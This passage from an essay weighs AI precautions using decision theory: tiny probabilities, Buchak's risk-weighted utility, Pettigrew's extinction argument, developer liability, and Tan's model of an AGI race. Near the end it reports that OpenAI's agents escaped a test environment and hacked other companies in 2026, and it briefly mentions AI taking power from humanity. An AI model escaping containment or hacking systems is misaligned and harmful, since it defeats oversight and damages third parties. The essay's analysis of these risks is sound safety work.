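Bounded utility is the simplest reason to refuse the devil, as it was with Cowen's bets on a second Earth. If a long life already has close to the maximum utility, ten times as many years add almost none.

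Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has strange consequences. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of starting, and saves 1,000 people if it does. Engineers could modify it to save 10,000 people in 99 percent of the cases where it starts and 999 in the other 1 percent. That is clearly an improvement. After a thousand such changes, each of which multiplies the number saved in the normal case by ten and lowers the number saved in the bad case by one, the machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that the original machine was at least as good, even though every change improved it.

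If the total value of the world has a ceiling, the value of helping people also depends on how much good already exists elsewhere. Ending extreme poverty would hardly matter if enough happy beings had once lived in remote galaxies. Likewise, human extinction might be a small loss in a universe full of flourishing aliens. Few people would accept that how much to spend on AI safety depends on whether there is life in other galaxies.

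Another response is to ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Daniel Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. The proposed thresholds differ enormously. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon thought people could ignore a chance of 1 in 10,000, roughly a middle-aged man's chance of dying on a given day. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

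A threshold makes decisions depend on how finely people divide the outcomes. AI might cause extinction in thousands of slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, even if the total risk is 10 percent. Beckstead and Thomas consider a better version that ignores only the best and worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability. But with a threshold of 1 percent, an extinction risk of 0.9 percent would count for almost nothing, while a risk of 1.1 percent could determine the decision. Developers could also divide a dangerous project into steps. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and each of 1,000 steps carries a risk of 1 in 100,000, they could ignore the risk from every step and still run a total risk of about 1 percent.

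Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. He argues that intuitions against it deserve little trust, since people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In the studies he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million, and many people rated an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

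Those findings weaken the intuition against fanaticism, but they don't show that fanaticism is true. A fanatic has no principled way to refuse Pascal's mugger. Beckstead and Thomas argue that such a person would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit. Someone who merely suspects that recklessness is right has a similar problem if they maximize expected utility across moral theories, because the enormous stakes in the reckless theory can dominate their choices.

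### From 10 percent to one in a billion

These disputes matter only for some levels of AI risk. The table gives illustrative calculations, using a value of $10 million per life and counting only the 340 million people living in the United States.

| Chance of catastrophe | Value of removing it, per American | Value for the United States | Share of the risk that a $100 billion precaution must remove |
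|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $1 million | $340 trillion | 0.03 percent |
| 1 percent | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 0.3 percent |
| 0.01 percent | $1,000 | $340 billion | 29 percent |
| One in a billion | 1 cent | $3.4 million | more than all of it |

The first two dollar values are too high to take literally, because Americans couldn't pay that much. In the earlier example, which measured value by the sacrifice they could make, removing a 10 percent risk was worth 33 to 60 percent of consumption. But $100 billion is a small enough cost that the last column is still a fair guide.

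At 10 or 1 percent, the case for precaution doesn't depend on any special view about tiny probabilities. People insure their houses against fires that are no more likely. Quiggin (2018) notes in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* that climate scientists call probabilities of up to 5 percent "extremely unlikely", a range that includes most of the risks people insure against. The remaining uncertainty at these levels is whether a precaution would work. To be worthwhile, a pause that cost the United States $1 trillion would have to remove about 3 percent of a 1 percent risk.

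A risk of 0.01 percent is about an American's chance of dying in a car crash in a given year, and people pay for seat belts and airbags to reduce that risk. Conventional values of a statistical life therefore still justify some precautions, but they would not justify a $1 trillion pause even if it removed the whole risk. The pause could be justified if the lives of all 8 billion people counted equally and it removed at least about an eighth of the risk. Whether the pause is worth its cost therefore depends on whose lives count, though anyone who used Buffon's threshold would ignore the risk altogether.

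If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, conventional values justify spending a few million dollars, or about $80 million if everyone in the world counts. Only counting an enormous number of future lives could justify a costly pause, and that requires accepting something close to fanaticism. The estimate would also be unreliable, because nobody could tell whether a pause lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion or raised it by that much by helping a careless rival.

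Most published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are far above that level, so comparing AI precautions in general to Pascal's mugging is a mistake. The comparison applies only if someone is nearly certain that AI is safe, or if a precaution would hardly change the risk.

A tiny reduction in risk can be worth paying for even if we ignore the far future. If one researcher's work lowered a 1 percent risk by one in a billion, that would be worth $3.4 million to Americans, probably more than the researcher's salary. If a threshold led each researcher to ignore such a small contribution, the whole risk could remain, even if thousands of researchers together could remove much of it. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that it doesn't defeat the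 case for giving great weight to the far future.

### When nobody knows the probability

Some people object to averaging estimates because it treats a guess like a measured frequency. Daniel Ellsberg described an example of this attitude in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People who can win a prize by drawing a particular color usually prefer the first urn, whichever color wins.

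No single set of probabilities can explain both preferences. Someone who prefers the first urn when red wins must think the second has less than a 50 percent chance of giving red. If they also prefer the first urn when black wins, they must think the second has less than a 50 percent chance of giving black. The two chances would add to less than 100 percent. Economists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion.

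Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the probabilities, generally makes precautions more attractive. An ambiguity-averse developer who is unsure whether a risk is 0.1 percent or 10 percent might act as if it were somewhere between the average of 5.05 percent and 10 percent. In a strict version that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, people judge each option by the worst probability they consider plausible, which here is 10 percent. Courbage and colleagues report that Arthur Snow found in 2011 that ambiguity-averse people spend more on prevention than they would if they knew the probability, and that this spending rises with their aversion.

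It is less clear whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable. A person who tosses a coin to choose a color has exactly a 50 percent chance of winning with either urn, so refusing to bet on the second looks like a mistake. Critics also object that it is unclear in these models how people should update their beliefs on new evidence, and that ambiguity-averse people may make plans they later refuse to carry out. These are serious weaknesses in a guide to pausing AI, since the main reason to pause may be to learn more. Ambiguity can also count against a precaution. If nobody knows how likely a pause is to help a careless rival, an ambiguity-averse person should worry about that too.

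### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin is a more extreme rule that ignores probabilities and recommends the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It would forbid crossing a street to pick up $10 because a person could be killed on the way, but people can also die at home, so it wouldn't clearly favor staying there either.

The precautionary principle in international law is milder. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the principle now covers human extinction from AI and that, together with the right to life, it obliges governments to regulate the technology. They point out that most experts who warn of extinction don't claim it is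 likely, only that nobody can rule it out. That is a good reason to reject unsettled science as an excuse for delay. But the Rio wording requires measures to be cost-effective, and it doesn't determine how long a pause should last or how much to spend on one.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that stronger versions of the precautionary principle are paralyzing. If a government must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, it can neither allow a new technology nor ban it, because both could be harmful. He proposed a limited version for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this version, governments may give special weight to the worst case, but they should still consider what a precaution costs and what new dangers it creates.

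A cheap precaution, such as testing a model for a few more weeks, easily satisfies Sunstein's conditions. A long pause might not, because it could cost trillions of dollars and people have some evidence, even if it is poor, about the probability of an AI catastrophe. A pause could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example by letting a careless developer take the lead or by delaying technology that could have stopped a pandemic. If extinction is possible whether or not developers pause, both options have the same worst outcome, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Someone then has to estimate, however roughly, which option makes extinction less likely.

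The danger from rivals can cancel the whole benefit of caution. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors racing to build AI that could destroy them both. A disaster harms each competitor equally whoever causes it, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a competitor races or waits. This result depends on the risk being the same whoever goes first. If a careful developer's system would carry a 5 percent risk and a careless rival's a 10 percent risk, stepping aside would double the risk. A pause could still reduce the risk if the rival also slowed down and used the time to make its system safer.

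## Aversion to risk in utility itself

In expected-utility theory, people can be averse to risk about money, years or lives, but not about utility. They have to be indifferent between a sure 50 units of utility and an even chance of 100 or nothing. Some philosophers think a rational person may prefer the sure 50. If they are right, a precaution against an AI catastrophe can be worth more than expected-utility theory implies. But the same aversion to risk can count against preventing extinction if some possible futures are worse than extinction.

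### The Allais choices

Much of the case against expected utility starts from the choices that Maurice Allais devised. Imagine a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, in which each option pays according to the ticket drawn:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Mixed gamble | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
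| 11 percent chance of $1 million | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10 percent chance of $5 million | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer the sure million to the mixed gamble, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. They will probably get nothing either way, so they choose the larger prize.

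No utilities fit both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, preferring the sure million means that 0.11 × *u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million). Preferring the 10 percent chance of $5 million means the opposite. As Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same within each pair whichever option a person takes, so under the independence axiom only the other 11 tickets should matter. Those 11 offer the same prizes in both pairs.

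Defenders of expected utility can call the preferences a mistake, or they can describe the outcomes more fully, for example by including regret. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million might bring regret, which would make it worse than getting nothing in a lottery that was always likely to pay nothing. The philosopher Lara Buchak instead denies that rationality requires maximizing expected utility.

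Some evidence suggests that people endorse the reasoning behind the Allais choices. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, describes a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon in which 40 percent of participants made these choices, but 80 percent judged a written argument for them more logical than the argument against. In a second experiment, about half judged the argument for them more logical. In a 2003 study by Adam Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people made similar choices. Of the seven who explained both of their choices, two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that suggest an irrational sensitivity to losses, and three gave a mix of both. So the choices alone don't show that someone is reasoning as Buchak's theory describes.

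### Buchak's theory

In *Risk and Tradeoffs* (2012), Buchak argues that people need three judgments to choose the means to their ends. They judge how much each outcome is worth and how likely each action is to lead to it. They also judge how far to risk something worse for a chance of something better. Expected-utility theory allows only one answer to that last question, while Buchak lets people choose their own. For a gamble with two outcomes, she gives the value as

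*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) × [*u*(better) − *u*(worse)]

where *p* is the chance of the better outcome and *r* is the person's risk function, which rises from 0 to 1 as *p* does. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives an even chance only a quarter of the weight of certainty. With more outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst utility and adds each step up, weighted by *r* of the chance of getting at least that far.

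Squaring the probability means valuing a gamble at the average result of playing it twice, independently, and keeping the worse result.

The theory can fit the Allais choices. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the sure million is worth 1, more than the mixed gamble, which is worth 0.99² + 0.1², or 0.9901. The 10 percent chance of $5 million is worth 0.02, more than the 0.0121 for an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

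Suppose that going ahead with an AI system has a utility of 100 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 99, so someone who maximizes expected utility would give up at most 1 unit to remove the risk. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², going ahead is worth 98.01, so the limit rises to 1.99. A precaution that removes the risk but lowers utility by 1.5 guarantees 98.5. That is less than 99, so the expected-utility maximizer should refuse the precaution, but more than 98.01, so the cautious person should accept it. This doesn't count risk aversion twice, since Buchak's utilities measure only how much outcomes are worth.

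For small risks, this risk function roughly doubles willingness to pay. Buchak thinks people may reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. If *r* is a power of *p*, a fivefold weighting raises the limit in the example from 1 to about 2.6. Published estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of 2.6, so the choice of estimate usually matters much more than the choice of risk function.

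Caution about utility can also increase how much people would give up to avoid death, whereas a higher γ reduces it. Suppose a precaution lowers the risk of extinction from 2 to 1 percent, and the utility people give up for it matters only if they survive. An expected-utility maximizer would give up about 1 unit, and someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would give up about 2. If the precaution lowered the risk from 99 to 98 percent, they would give up 50 and 75 units, respectively.

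Buchak's theory also gives someone who values all lives equally a reason to refuse Cowen's bet on a second Earth. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 51 percent chance of two Earths is worth only about half an Earth. A 51 percent chance of four is worth slightly more than one, so the same person should still accept the bet if the prize were four Earths.

### Sequences and bundles of risks

People who reject the independence axiom can end up worse off when they make several choices in a row. The philosopher James Joyce gives the example of Jacob, who has *r*(*p*) = *p*² and values each dollar equally. One bookmaker offers him, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event with a 30 percent chance happens. Another offers him 50 cents if he promises to pay $1 when the same event happens. If he accepts both offers, he makes 40 cents whatever happens. But the ticket alone is worth only 9 cents to him (0.3²),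 and he would want at least 51 cents for the promise alone (1 − 0.7²). If he considers each offer separately, he refuses both and misses out on a certain 40 cents.

Buchak replies that Jacob should plan ahead. If he knows about both offers, he should see that accepting both is best and buy the ticket as the first step. If he doesn't know that another offer is coming, he misses the free money through ignorance, which isn't irrational.

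Her reply works for Jacob because he still wants to make the promise once he holds the ticket, but some plans are harder to keep. Suppose someone has chosen the sure million and then learns that the winning ticket is between 90 and 100. They would now like to swap the million, which they value at 1, for a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which they value at 1.65. But planning to make that swap is the same as choosing the mixed gamble, which they rejected at the start. A developer with such preferences might commit to a pause and later want to abandon it, even if it had foreseen everything it learned since. To keep to the pause, it would have to bind itself or resolve to stick to the plan.

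Bundling many small risks raises another difficulty. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², a person should refuse an even chance of gaining 3 units or losing 2, which is worth −0.75. But a hundred such independent bets are worth about +36 together, because the gains and losses mostly cancel out. Since everyone faces many risks over a lifetime, it isn't clear when to consider a bet on its own. Buchak accepts that a bet's value depends on the other bets a person has and expects to face. A company that makes hundreds of small, recoverable decisions should therefore be almost neutral about the risk in each.

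Extinction risks don't cancel out in this way, because one failure ends everything. If an AI project has ten steps that each carry a 1 percent risk of extinction, an expected-utility maximizer would give up at most 9.6 units to remove all the risk, while a risk-averse person with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would give up at most 18.2. So even when the steps are bundled, the risk-averse person would still give up nearly twice as much.

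Other uncertainty about the future can weaken the effect. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg point out that even $1 million is a gamble, since nobody knows how their life will go with it. When they replaced each prize in the Allais choices with a wide enough spread of possible utilities, Buchak's theory no longer fit the choices for any risk function of the form they tried. Buchak answers that more realistic, lopsided spreads fit better, and that people in thought experiments take the prizes at face value.

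But she agrees that the theory applies to complete outcomes, which matters for AI. In the worked example, survival was certain to be worth 100. If survival is instead equally likely to be worth 50 or 150, someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would give up at most slightly less than 1.5 to remove the 1 percent risk of extinction, so they should refuse the precaution that requires giving up 1.5.

### Choosing for other people

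People may be free to choose how much risk to take with their own lives, but an AI developer takes risks for everyone. Buchak holds that someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak concludes we should be very cautious in choices that mainly affect future generations, because we can't know how those people will feel about risk.

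In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew defends a weaker rule, that cautious people deserve extra weight when a choice could harm them. He imagines the leader of eight climbers who are roped together below a dangerous stretch. If she falls, everyone will be badly injured. She has no time to ask the others, but she knows that three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He doesn't give cautious people a veto, so a government may build nuclear power stations even if a cautious minority objects.

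Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case by consent instead. The leader shouldn't expose others to a serious risk of harm that they haven't agreed to. Consent also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. This seems the better explanation, and it gives people, whatever their risk functions, a complaint against a developer that exposes them to a risk of extinction without asking. But a cautious policy can also go against people's wishes, since a dying patient might gladly accept some risk from AI for a chance of a cure.

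Deferring to future people is harder, because our choices affect who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who could have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different child in her stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up to be cautious. The later child would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever child she has, deferring to that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have had the other one.

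Mogensen adds that we can't calculate how good a gamble is for someone who might never exist, because that person has no level of welfare in outcomes where they don't exist. So there may be good reason to be extra cautious on behalf of people alive today, but the argument doesn't easily extend to future generations.

### When survival could be worse than extinction

Cautious people give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and extinction may not be one of them. Suppose that extinction has a utility of 0 and that survival leads either to a flourishing future worth 100 or to a miserable one worth −100. If survival brings a 10 percent chance of misery, it has an expected utility of 80 and is worth 62 to a cautious person with *r*(*p*) = *p*². That person would still give up more utility than an expected-utility maximizer to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, about 1.4 units compared with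 0.8. But if the chance of misery is 30 percent, survival has an expected utility of 40 but is worth −2 to the cautious person, who would therefore prefer extinction.

Aversion to risk is therefore a dependable reason to prevent extinction only if nothing worse could happen. If something worse is possible, whether risk aversion favors preventing extinction depends on the probabilities.

Pettigrew argues that plausible probabilities can favor earlier extinction. He imagines a donor who can give money to a charity that works to prevent extinction or to one that works toward a peaceful, painless end to humanity. His argument has four premises:

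1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is Buchak's.
3. The chooser should use their own probabilities and attitude to risk, but should measure utility by moral value.
4. In our present situation, this calculation favors hastening extinction for anyone who is moderately averse to risk.

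It follows that moderately risk-averse donors should support the charity that works toward extinction. A stronger version of the argument changes the third premise so that donors combine the risk attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to cautious people. Since most people are averse to risk, even donors who don't mind risk should then support that charity.

Pettigrew supports the fourth premise with a simple model. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person, and the best and worst futures each contain 10 billion people for a billion years.

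| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99 percent |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 percent |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. By expected utility, the donor should clearly try to prevent extinction, because doing so adds about a billion years of happy life on average.

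Now suppose the donor has *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵, and so values an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 35. The weight of the happy future falls to about 1 in 32 million, while that of the miserable one rises to about 1 in 7 million. Although the happy future is a hundred times as likely, the miserable one has almost five times as much weight, so the donor should prefer extinction.

Pettigrew doesn't recommend that anyone act on this. He thinks many readers will reject the moral theory behind the calculation instead, and he takes no side.

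Someone who thinks ending humanity is wrong however the utilities add up can reject the first premise. The second premise depends on whether Buchak can answer the objections to her theory. Mogensen mainly objects to the stronger version of the third. He imagines two people with Allais preferences and two policies. One policy gives both people the gambles they prefer and the other gives both the gambles they reject, but the two policies pay the same total winnings whichever ticket is drawn. Respect for their attitudes is a reason to choose the policy they both want, while someone who cares only about total welfare should be indifferent. Pettigrew replies that people deserve a say in the choice of risk function, though not in the final decision. Mogensen answers that going against what both people want would still be disrespectful.

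The fourth premise is the weakest, because it depends on guesses about very unlikely futures. With *r*(*p*) = *p*¹·⁵, the recommendation reverses if the chance of the miserable future is 1 in 25 million instead of 1 in 10 million, or if the happy future is three times as good as the miserable one is bad. These figures are recalculated from Pettigrew's model, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. Pettigrew found that his result holds under large changes in the chance of extinction and in the effect of a donation. It is less secure if donations can also improve the future for those who live in it, unless the donor is more cautious.

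Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that working for extinction is a poor way to prevent misery. It would be better to reduce the threat of permanent totalitarianism, for example, and so make a happy future more likely. They also doubt that extinction could be voluntary. Trying to cause it by starting wars or rushing advanced AI might leave survivors in a much worse world, since AI could take power from humanity without killing everyone. People who fear such a future more than extinction therefore have another reason to support careful AI development. But they should reject a precaution that makes extinction less likely by making permanent oppression more likely.

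### Wanting to have made a difference

People who say they are averse to risk sometimes mean that they don't want their efforts to be wasted. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from aversion to bad outcomes. Its example is Evie, who has $1,000 to give away. She believes that work to prevent extinction does the most good on average, but her gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of being what saves humanity. If she pays for malaria nets instead, she is much more likely to help someone. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Hilary Greaves said that anyone who wants to be sure of making a difference should avoid work on extinction risk.

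The two kinds of aversion can lead to opposite decisions about the same precaution. In the worked example, someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who cared about how the world turned out would give up as much as 1.99 to remove a 1 percent risk of losing 100. If they instead applied the same risk function to the difference they make, the precaution would be worth only 0.01² × 100, or 0.01, because it has a 1 percent chance of saving 100 and a 99 percent chance of being unnecessary. An expected-utility maximizer would give up as much as 1 in either case.

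Greaves and colleagues argue that someone who wants the world to be better shouldn't be averse to risk in the difference they make. Suppose a coin toss will decide how good the world is, and a donor can choose between two projects:

| Choice | World if heads | World if tails | Difference made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | none |
| Steady project | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| Uneven project | 10 | 21 | 0 or 21 |

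The steady project gives an even chance of 10 or 20 and the uneven one an even chance of 10 or 21, so the uneven project is better for the world, however cautious the donor is about outcomes. But a donor with *r*(*p*) = *p*² who wants to be sure of making a difference would choose the steady project, because an even chance of adding 21 is worth only 5.25 to them.

Groups of such donors can also do worse than they need to. In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, and a risky one, which saves four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will succeed, so together they are certain to save four lives and do no harm. But if each wants to be sure of making a difference, both choose the safe project, and together they save four lives but do some harm. Similarly, funders of AI safety might all avoid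 research projects that will each probably fail, even if it is almost certain that one of them will work.

The forum post *Better difference-making views* suggests ways around these objections, such as ranking each choice's possible outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with those of doing nothing. In the coin example, the uneven project would then add 10 to the worst outcome and 11 to the best, so the donor would choose it. But this doesn't improve the case for a precaution against an unlikely catastrophe, which would still appear to cost something and achieve nothing 99 percent of the time.

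Greaves and colleagues accept that people may want their own lives to have meaning, and that a gift that probably changes nothing can feel like a wasted sacrifice. But they doubt that this concern makes sense for those who find meaning in helping others, since they should care most about how the people they help fare.

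## Why a developer's choice can differ from society's

A precaution can benefit society by far more than it costs and still lose money for the company that takes it. Suppose an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, and a developer can lower its chance from 1 percent to 0.5 percent by spending $5 billion. That reduces society's expected loss by $50 billion, ten times the cost. But a developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion. Its expected loss falls by only $2.5 billion, so if it cares only about expected profit, it should decline.

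### A loss larger than the company

Limited liability causes the gap. Shareholders can lose what they invested in a company, but courts can't take their houses or savings to pay its debts. In the example, victims could collect at most 5 percent of the damage. Lawyers call people or companies judgment-proof if they can't pay the damages a court might award. A judgment-proof company takes too little care because it ignores the harm it could never pay for, a problem the economist Steven Shavell analyzed in 1986. The $5 billion precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $1 trillion to lose.

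A cap on losses also makes a company act as if it liked risk. One system might have a 10 percent chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and another a 0.5 percent chance of causing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion in both cases, so a risk-averse society should prefer the first system. But the developer's owners should prefer the second, however risk averse they are about their own money, because either disaster would bankrupt the company and the $10 trillion one is 20 times less likely.

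Limited assets can also encourage care, as Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990. If a disaster happens anyway, the money spent on safety reduces what the victims can collect, so they bear part of its cost. This effect is small when disasters are unlikely. In the example, it lowers the developer's expected cost from $5 billion to $4.975 billion.

Trout, who counts rare losses above $100 million as catastrophic, finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they would owe. They could plausibly pay for a disaster that costs tens of billions of dollars, but no company could pay for one that costs $10 trillion.

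### Owners, founders and managers

The developer's choice also depends on who owns it. Suppose one founder owned the whole $500 billion company, had $50 billion of other wealth, and had logarithmic utility. She would pay up to $6.6 billion for the precaution, because she would lose most of her wealth in the disaster. Investors who each hold a small stake have no such reason for caution, and would together pay only $2.5 billion.

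Diversified investors have a different reason to want the precaution, since they also own shares in other companies that the disaster would damage. If $2 trillion of the harm fell on other listed companies, the precaution would save their shareholders another $10 billion on average. People who owned shares in every company should then want the developer to spend the $5 billion. But its managers are usually responsible for the value of their own company, not for the rest of their shareholders' portfolios.

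Jones guesses that founders may be bolder than most people. Competition can produce reckless decisions even if every founder is cautious. Suppose five developers independently assess a dangerous system, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 percent. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse.

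Managers have their own reasons to put off safety spending. They often hold a post for only a few years, and investors judge them by quarterly earnings. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a manager who stays for four years has a 96 percent chance of leaving before it happens, but the cost of preventing it appears in this year's accounts.

Financial trouble can make this worse. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor profits spends even less on safety than its limited assets alone would lead it to spend. A company that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident may spend more than is efficient, because its owners would also lose all future profits. An AI developer that needs to keep raising money to stay in the race is probably more like the first company.

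Developers underspend on safety partly because some of the benefits go to others. Research that makes one company's models safer also helps its rivals, who pay nothing for it. An accident at one company can also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power's.

Other effects can make a developer too cautious. If delaying a medical AI would save its developer $3 billion in expected lawsuit costs and cost it $2 billion in profit, the developer gains by delaying. But if the delay also cost patients $10 billion in lost health, society might be better off with an earlier release.

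### A race that both sides would rather avoid

Even a decision-maker with everything to lose may skip a precaution if a rival is close behind. Tan models two states, both neutral about risk, that race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work that people can. AGI is worth *V* if it is safe, which it is with probability π. This probability rises with the time spent on safety research. If the AGI is unsafe, each state loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it. Deployment costs *I*, and the state that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize. The expected payoffs are:

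- Going first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both cases and cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is therefore better than coming second whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

But going first is better than having nobody deploy only if

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π]

Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". In that range a state prefers deploying to coming second, even though it expects to lose by deploying. The worse the catastrophe would be, the wider the range.

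Suppose the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), deployment costs $0.1 trillion, a catastrophe would cost each state $50 trillion, and the AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe. The suicide region then runs from a prize of about $0.1 trillion to one of $5.7 trillion. With a prize of $3 trillion, a state can expect to lose $2.4 trillion if it goes first and $5 trillion if it comes second. A planner who counted both states' losses would deploy only if the prize were above $11.2 trillion.

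Tan concludes that rational rivals will race, but this assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy. The table instead shows one state's expected payoff, in trillions of dollars, if both states choose at the same time and each is equally likely to be first when both deploy.

| Prize and choice | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| $3 trillion, wait | 0 | −5 |
| $3 trillion, deploy | −2.4 | −3.7 |
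| $8 trillion, wait | 0 | −5 |
| $8 trillion, deploy | +2.1 | −1.45 |

With a prize of $3 trillion, which is inside the suicide region, each state should wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. They would race only out of fear that the other will deploy. With a prize of $8 trillion, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each should deploy whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Trust is then not enough to stop them from deploying.

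A 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for RAND, a research organization, also found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model applies before a race begins, while his assumes the race is already under way. His assumption may fit the United States and China, but it is a claim about how governments behave, which the mathematics can't establish.

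Tan adds that each state may believe its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. At most one of them can be right, but the belief gives both a reason to race. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 90 percent and its rival's at 80 percent. By its own estimate, each state then lowers its expected loss from catastrophe by $5 trillion if it beats its rival, so it would race even if the prize were worth nothing. The people most worried about a catastrophe may therefore race hardest.

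Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not stop the race, because it would only raise people's estimates of *D*. Events in the summer of 2026 are weak evidence against this. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the incident forced the company to pause its model training. But a temporary pause by one company does not end the race. Tan accepts that a warning could work if it led governments to change the incentives.

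### Does a lone pause only hand over the lead?

Many people in the industry think a lone pause would achieve nothing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarizes their argument that no company or country can slow AI development alone. A lone pause achieves nothing only if the developer's rivals are close to building the same system and would be no more careful when they do. The pause must also fail to slow them down or persuade them to pause too.

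If any of these premises is false, a lone pause can still lower the risk. In the earlier illustration, three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly risk of causing a catastrophe for 18 months had a 42 percent chance of causing one between them. If one company paused throughout and the others carried on as before, the chance would fall to 30 percent. The benefit would disappear only if the other two raised their monthly risks to about 1.5 percent each, which might happen if they gained the pausing company's customers and engineers and used them to move faster.

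A pause by the leader can also slow followers that learn from its models, as the AI Futures Project expects for China. A single American company would gain less time by pausing than the country would by halting all development, because the company's domestic rivals would keep going. But the company can still use part of its lead for safety without losing all of it, as Anthropic did when it delayed its Mythos models.

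A developer that won't pause alone can promise to pause if its rivals do. With the $3 trillion prize above, the promise would be enough if each side could check that the other was keeping it. With the $8 trillion prize, each side would gain by cheating, so the promise would also need a penalty for cheating. Checking is hard because outsiders can't easily tell what a data center is computing. The think tank IFP wants the US government and industry to develop tools for checking together, and to build a data center whose work outsiders can fully verify.

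Good monitoring of rivals' progress could reduce the pressure to rush for most of the race but make its end more dangerous. Tan points out that a state that knew its rival was years from success would have time to be careful, while one that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system first.

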